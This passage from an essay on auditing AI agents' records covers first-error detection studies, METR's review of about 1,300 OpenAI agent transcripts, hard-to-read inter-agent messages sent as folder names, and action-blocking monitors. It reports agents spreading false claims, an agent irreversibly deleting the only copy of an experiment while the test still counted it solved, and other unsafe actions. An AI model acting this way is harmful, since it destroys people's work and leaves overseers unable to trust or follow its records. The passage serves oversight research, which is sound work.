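| Software engineering | 28 | 26.8% | 48.7% |
| Computer use | 33 | 32.3% | 54.2% |
| Scientific data analysis | 10 | 63.2% | 84.2% |

The table alone can't show that length caused the difference, because the scientific runs were a different kind of task and only 38 of them had failed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compared runs within each of its datasets and also found that models were 11 to 22 points less accurate at identifying the first error on the longest quarter of runs. The models often missed small factual errors in long texts.

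People did reasonably well in Rahman and colleagues' study, but agreement between two readers doesn't measure how often both are wrong. The researchers also say that agents now produce too many runs of this length for people to read. *SearchAuditor* (2026) likewise describes manual inspection of search agents' records as scaling poorly.

A shared store also makes errors harder to trace, because workers can repeat what they read. In an example from *RecordRoute* (2026), one agent makes a false claim and another repeats it, so the error appears at both steps. An auditor who blames the second agent will try to fix the wrong part of the system. Some failures also have no single origin. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the problem built up gradually.

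These results may improve. The six models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but nothing as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. So part of the difficulty is a lack of training for this task.

### A record of more than a thousand agents

The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged through shared storage in July 2026 led to one of the largest audits of agents' records publicly described so far. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

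The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits. They say these agents were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement, and that their work was hard to spot-check because both the transcripts and the agents' analyses were often difficult to interpret. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that one of the models involved in the incident had also done the analysis.

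Readable messages still helped METR a great deal in reconstructing complicated events. It traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which would have been much harder if the agents had exchanged only internal states. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks that future investigators have more than the written record and also be able to interview staff and run the models again in similar situations.

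### Notes written for someone else

The METR investigation also shows that a reviewer can read every word of a note and still misunderstand it. The agents often mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators thought was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the work. The messages were hard to follow partly because agents sent them by creating folders, so each message had to fit in a folder name. One request for help was a long string of capitals, abbreviations and agents' names joined by underscores.

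*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, which is whether the text includes the reasoning behind the answer. The note "cap fine, see earlier" may be enough for a worker that has just read the liability clause, but a reviewer would find it hard to follow and learn little of the reasoning from it. Designers could require fuller notes, but these would take longer to write and make the record larger.

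Notes can also become specialised without anyone intending it, as the trained summaries in *InftyThink+* may have done.

### Reading in time

A reviewer may find a mistake too late to correct it. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, 75% of them irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The test still counted the task as solved. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a quick search of a searchable record is not necessarily enough.

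Scout's practical benefit came from picking the best of the finished attempts, which raised success on a set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. This works only when the system can discard the other attempts.

Reading can prevent harm if it happens before anyone acts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's plan grader would work this way, and Korbak and colleagues suggest that a monitor could block a suspicious action or replace it with a safer one. However, false alarms do more harm at this stage because they can interrupt correct work. When asked which software engineering runs had failed, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but its results imply that it also flagged more than half of the 294 correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the correct runs and missed two-thirds of the failures. Judging one short note may be easier than judging a whole run.

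A store could hold every note until a reviewer approves it. The price worker's line about not needing to read the small print would then reach the renewal worker only if the reviewer approved it. The reviewer would play much the same role as a parent, so this restores some isolation rather than making up for its loss. But the reviewer's job is harder, because a parent checks an answer to its own question, while the reviewer has to judge how a note might affect any worker that later opens the store.
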